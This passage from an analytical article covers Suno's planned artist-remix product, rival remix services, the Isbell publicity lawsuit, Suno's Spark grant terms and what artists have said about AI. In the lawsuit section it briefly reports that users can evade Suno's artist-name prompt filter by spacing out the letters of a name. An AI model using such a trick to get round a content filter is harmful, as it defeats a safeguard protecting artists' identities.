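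A star who joined Suno might also anger other musicians. On 23 February, artist representatives published an open letter, "Say No to Suno", which called the company a "brazen smash and grab" platform. The signatories included Ron Gubitz, who runs the Music Artists Coalition that Azoff founded, and Helienne Lindvall, president of the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Artist representatives launch ‘Say No To Suno’ campaign*. They objected to training on artists' work without permission and to AI songs that dilute human musicians' royalty pools. The v6 models partly resolve the complaint about training but not the one about dilution, because subscribers can still release v6 songs on streaming services.

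### How rival services compare

Several other companies have launched or announced ways for fans to alter well-known music, so an artist who likes the idea does not have to choose Suno.

| Service | Artist's consent | Payment to artists | Price to fans | Can remixes leave? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suno | Opt-in | Promised, method undisclosed | Not announced | Not announced | Planned, no date |
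| Spotify | Opt-in, even if the label has signed | Royalties from plays of remixes | $4–5 a month under consideration | Playlists within Spotify planned | Planned for early 2027 |
| Udio (Starstruck) | Opt-in, with limits on use | For training and for each use | Paid tiers | No | In development in September |
| Klay | Not detailed | Probably per stream | Subscription | Not detailed | Not launched as of September |
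| Universal and ElevenLabs | Opt-in | Promised, method undisclosed | Not announced | Not announced | Planned, no date |
| Deezer Remix Lab | Explicit consent from artists and rights holders | Per stream | Part of the Deezer app | Made and streamed in the app | Launched in France, June 2026 |

Deezer's remix tool is the only one known to have launched, and it deliberately uses no AI. Fans in France can change a song's tempo, add reverb or shift its style on the pages of selected artists, according to *Deezer launches a remix tool that does not use AI* (Constantin, 2026). Artists earn money from every stream of the remixed tracks. If many Deezer users remixed songs regularly, that would be encouraging for Suno, although AI can change a song much more than Deezer's tool can. Neither Deezer nor any of the other companies appears to have published figures on remix use or payouts.

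Udio has probably given the most detailed account of a closed platform. Music Business Worldwide's *Udio’s licensed AI music app will be called Starstruck* reports three ways of keeping songs inside the app: encrypted streams, inaudible watermarks, and fingerprints that distributors could use to block copies. Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026) reports that Udio adopted a commercial copy-protection service for its streams in July. Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, has also suggested letting customers on higher tiers remix new releases early. That could appeal to labels because it would make remixing part of an album campaign.

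Klay has the widest support from the major labels. By November 2025 it had agreements with Universal, Sony and Warner and with their publishing companies. It plans to let subscribers change the mix or style of existing recordings, and it has built an attribution system to work out whom to pay. In his September note, Kyncl wrote about the Klay and Udio services as future launches.

Universal and the AI audio company ElevenLabs announced their own platform on 10 September, the day after Suno launched v6. Universal Music Group (2026) promises remixes, mashups and new interpretations of tracks from participating artists. The platform will also offer "personalized vocal experiences", according to ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026), but it has no name or release date yet.

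Spotify is probably the most serious competitor because artists' listeners are already there. It signed deals with Universal in May, Merlin and the publisher Kobalt in August, and Believe in October. At the end of October it was still negotiating with Sony and Warner, even though Kyncl had named it in September among the partners whose services would increase Warner's revenue. Until Spotify and Warner reach a deal, Suno can offer Warner's artists paid remixes and Spotify can't.

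The Spotify negotiations also provide the best evidence so far of how artists respond. Spotify and Universal have been meeting artists individually, because each one decides whether to take part. One person familiar with the plans told the Financial Times that today's major stars had been harder to sign than some veteran acts. This is a single anonymous remark, but it makes sense. Veteran acts may have little new music to promote, and remixes could introduce their old songs to younger listeners. Current stars already have plenty of attention and may not want many altered versions of a single to appear in its first week.

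Söderström used the same group as his example, saying that artists from the 1980s and 1990s now have to hope that another artist covers or remixes their songs, and that the tool would let their fans do it. He has also said that Spotify doesn't expect to have every artist. A remix service could be a decent business with veteran acts alone, but that wouldn't mean today's biggest names had accepted remixes.

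Artists may be able to join more than one remix service. Believe has signed with both Suno and Spotify, and its artists can decide about each one. For Spotify, Believe and TuneCore will first ask artists and labels whether they want to consider AI programmes, then ask those who say yes about Spotify's tool. Artists who have agreed to one remix service may find the next decision easier, or they may conclude that one is enough.

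### Missing stars and the dispute with Universal

Universal and Sony, which are both suing Suno, have not licensed their music to it, and this is the most obvious gap in its plans. Universal's roster includes Taylor Swift, Olivia Rodrigo and Kendrick Lamar, so Suno can't offer remixes of their recordings, no matter how much it pays or how keen they might be. Universal's and Sony's publishing arms could also keep some Warner singers' songs out of the product, as Round Hill does in the example of Ana's single.

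Universal's chief digital officer, Michael Nash, indicated in February that the issue of closed platforms was a key reason Universal had not settled with Suno, according to Music Business Worldwide's *After Universal, Warner, and Merlin deals, now Udio inks licensing agreement*. Keeping fan remixes inside Suno's app might remove Universal's objection to that product, but subscribers could still download ordinary v6 songs, and the claims over past training would remain. Universal also needs Suno less now that it has agreements with Spotify, Udio, Klay and ElevenLabs.

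### The Isbell lawsuit

On 31 August, Jason Isbell filed a proposed class action against Suno in federal court in Massachusetts. David Lowery of the bands Cracker and Camper Van Beethoven, the blues musician Guy Forsyth and the saxophonist Eduardo Calle joined him. They rely mainly on the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their names and identities. They make no copyright claim.

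In *Class Action Complaint*, Isbell, Lowery and colleagues (2026) argue that Suno built its models so that a musician's name works as a "retrieval key". When they typed in only "Jason Isbell", Suno produced an Americana song called "Paper Bell", with what they describe as his clear male vocals and country twang. Typing in only "Buddy Guy" produced a slow Chicago blues called "Stone Blues in My Shoes", with vocals that they say evoke his voice. They don't claim that any of the songs copies a particular recording.

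They also accuse Suno of storing "voiceprints" without the written consent that Illinois law requires. Voiceprints are measurements of features such as pitch and breathing that could identify a singer. The complaint has 17 counts and doesn't specify damages, but Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno* reports that the plaintiffs put the total at stake above $5 million, the threshold for bringing such a case in federal court. They also want Suno to hand over its profits from the alleged conduct.

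Suno's spokesperson replied that the platform exists "to help people create new, original music, not to trade on anyone's name" (Houghton, 2026, *Suno steals Artist Identities, Jason Isbell wants to stop it*). On 3 November, Suno asked the judge to dismiss the case. Its lawyers compare a name in a prompt to a producer asking musicians for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe" and say the First Amendment protects this, according to Klein (2026), in *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*. They also argue that states can't use publicity laws to protect musical style because Congress chose not to protect it.

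Suno also says its model never receives an artist's name. Software converts "Duran Duran", for example, into the tags "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock". This could explain much of what the plaintiffs found, since tags for electric Chicago blues would produce something in Buddy Guy's style even if the model had never learned his name. The tags would not so easily explain a close match to his voice, if the court finds one. The plaintiffs say users can also get around the filter by putting spaces between the letters of a name.

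The plaintiffs' examples come from v4.5, v5 and v5.5, which Suno has since retired. The case still matters for artist remixes because the plaintiffs argue that a label's licence for a recording doesn't include the performer's identity. They point to Warner's agreement, which promises artists control over their names and voices. If they are right, Suno can't get the right to use a star's identity from her label unless she has given the label that right.

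The ruling could also affect what artists can charge. If Suno wins, its users can keep typing a star's name to get music in roughly that style, so an official product would have to offer something more, such as the star's actual vocals. If Isbell wins, Suno may need permission before it responds to a name at all, and famous artists would be in a stronger negotiating position. Suno's defence is slightly awkward because it argues that a musician's name is free to use as a description of a sound while the company prepares to pay musicians for products built around them.

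### Spark and the Mary J. Blige advertisement

Suno already has a programme that pays musicians directly. Spark, announced in June, offers independent artists marketing support, writing camps and grants ranging from thousands to tens of thousands of dollars. In return, artists must promote each song on several social media platforms and mention that they made it with Suno, according to Stereogum's *$5.4B AI Music Company Suno Announces Indie Incubator* (2026). These terms have made some people more suspicious of the company.

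The contract has a clause titled "Good Vibes Only". Houghton (2026), in *Suno Offers Cash As Formidable Lawyer Joins Artists' Lawsuit*, reports that artists who take the money may never portray Suno or its products negatively. Suno can use their names and images in promotion indefinitely, and the artists may not work with rival AI music companies until 60 days after the programme ends. Both Houghton and Stereogum are openly hostile to Suno, but their main criticisms concern terms that Suno wrote.

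Companies often ask the people they sponsor not to criticize them, but a permanent ban is harsh for a grant of a few thousand dollars. A star's lawyers would probably strike it out. Less famous artists might have to accept it, and if Suno used similar terms for remixes, an artist who earned very little from them could not warn others. Because Spark artists cannot criticize Suno, their praise is also weak evidence that musicians like working with the company.

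Suno damaged its reputation again at the end of August with an advertisement featuring the singer Mary J. Blige, who had not authorized it. HOT 97's *Suno Pulls R&B Singer Mary J. Blige’s AI Ad After Unauthorized Deal* reports that Suno said it had made a deal with someone who claimed to be her official representative, and that it ended the campaign once it learned the truth. By that account Suno was deceived, but it also failed to make certain who was agreeing on her behalf, which a company that plans to offer artists' voices and names has to do.

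### What artists have said

No major artist appears to have publicly agreed or refused to join Suno's planned remix product. Suno has not published any terms, so artists' general views on AI are the best available guide to whether they would join.

Olivia Rodrigo told The Hollywood Reporter in October, "I would never use AI in any of my music", and called this a "hard line". She was talking about how she makes her own records, so she could let fans remix them without contradicting herself. She still seems unlikely to be among the first to sign up, and Suno would need a deal with Universal before it could ask her.

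SZA, who records for Sony's RCA label, has been more hostile. Stereogum reports that she has spoken out against AI's exploitation of Black artists and criticized musicians who use AI.

Diplo takes the opposite view. In an April interview quoted in *SZA Slams ‘Disgusting’ Artists Using AI*, he said that "there's no fighting AI" and that he could "get the best voice from AI". His comments support the technology but aren't much of an argument for paid remixes, because producers and fans have less reason to pay for Ana's voice if they are just as happy with an invented one.

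Grimes is a closer precedent. In 2023, when other artists were finding unauthorized copies of their voices online, she let fans use her voice in their own productions. Ali Gatie, who already lets fans remix his songs on Suno, sees an opportunity in fan remixes if someone can make them profitable. Both made the choice themselves, and neither case shows that an artist at the top of the charts would do the same.

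Remixing with Suno has caused trouble even for the producer Timbaland, one of its best-known supporters. In June 2025 he posted a demo made with Suno, and fans noticed that it closely resembled a beat by another producer, K Fresh Music, whose spoken signature was still audible in the track. *Timbaland Suno Highlight the Legal Risks of AI Music Tools* (Naraghi, 2025) reports that Timbaland said he had only wanted to show how Suno could turn songs into remixes and had not planned to profit from it. When that failed to calm people down, he apologized to K Fresh.
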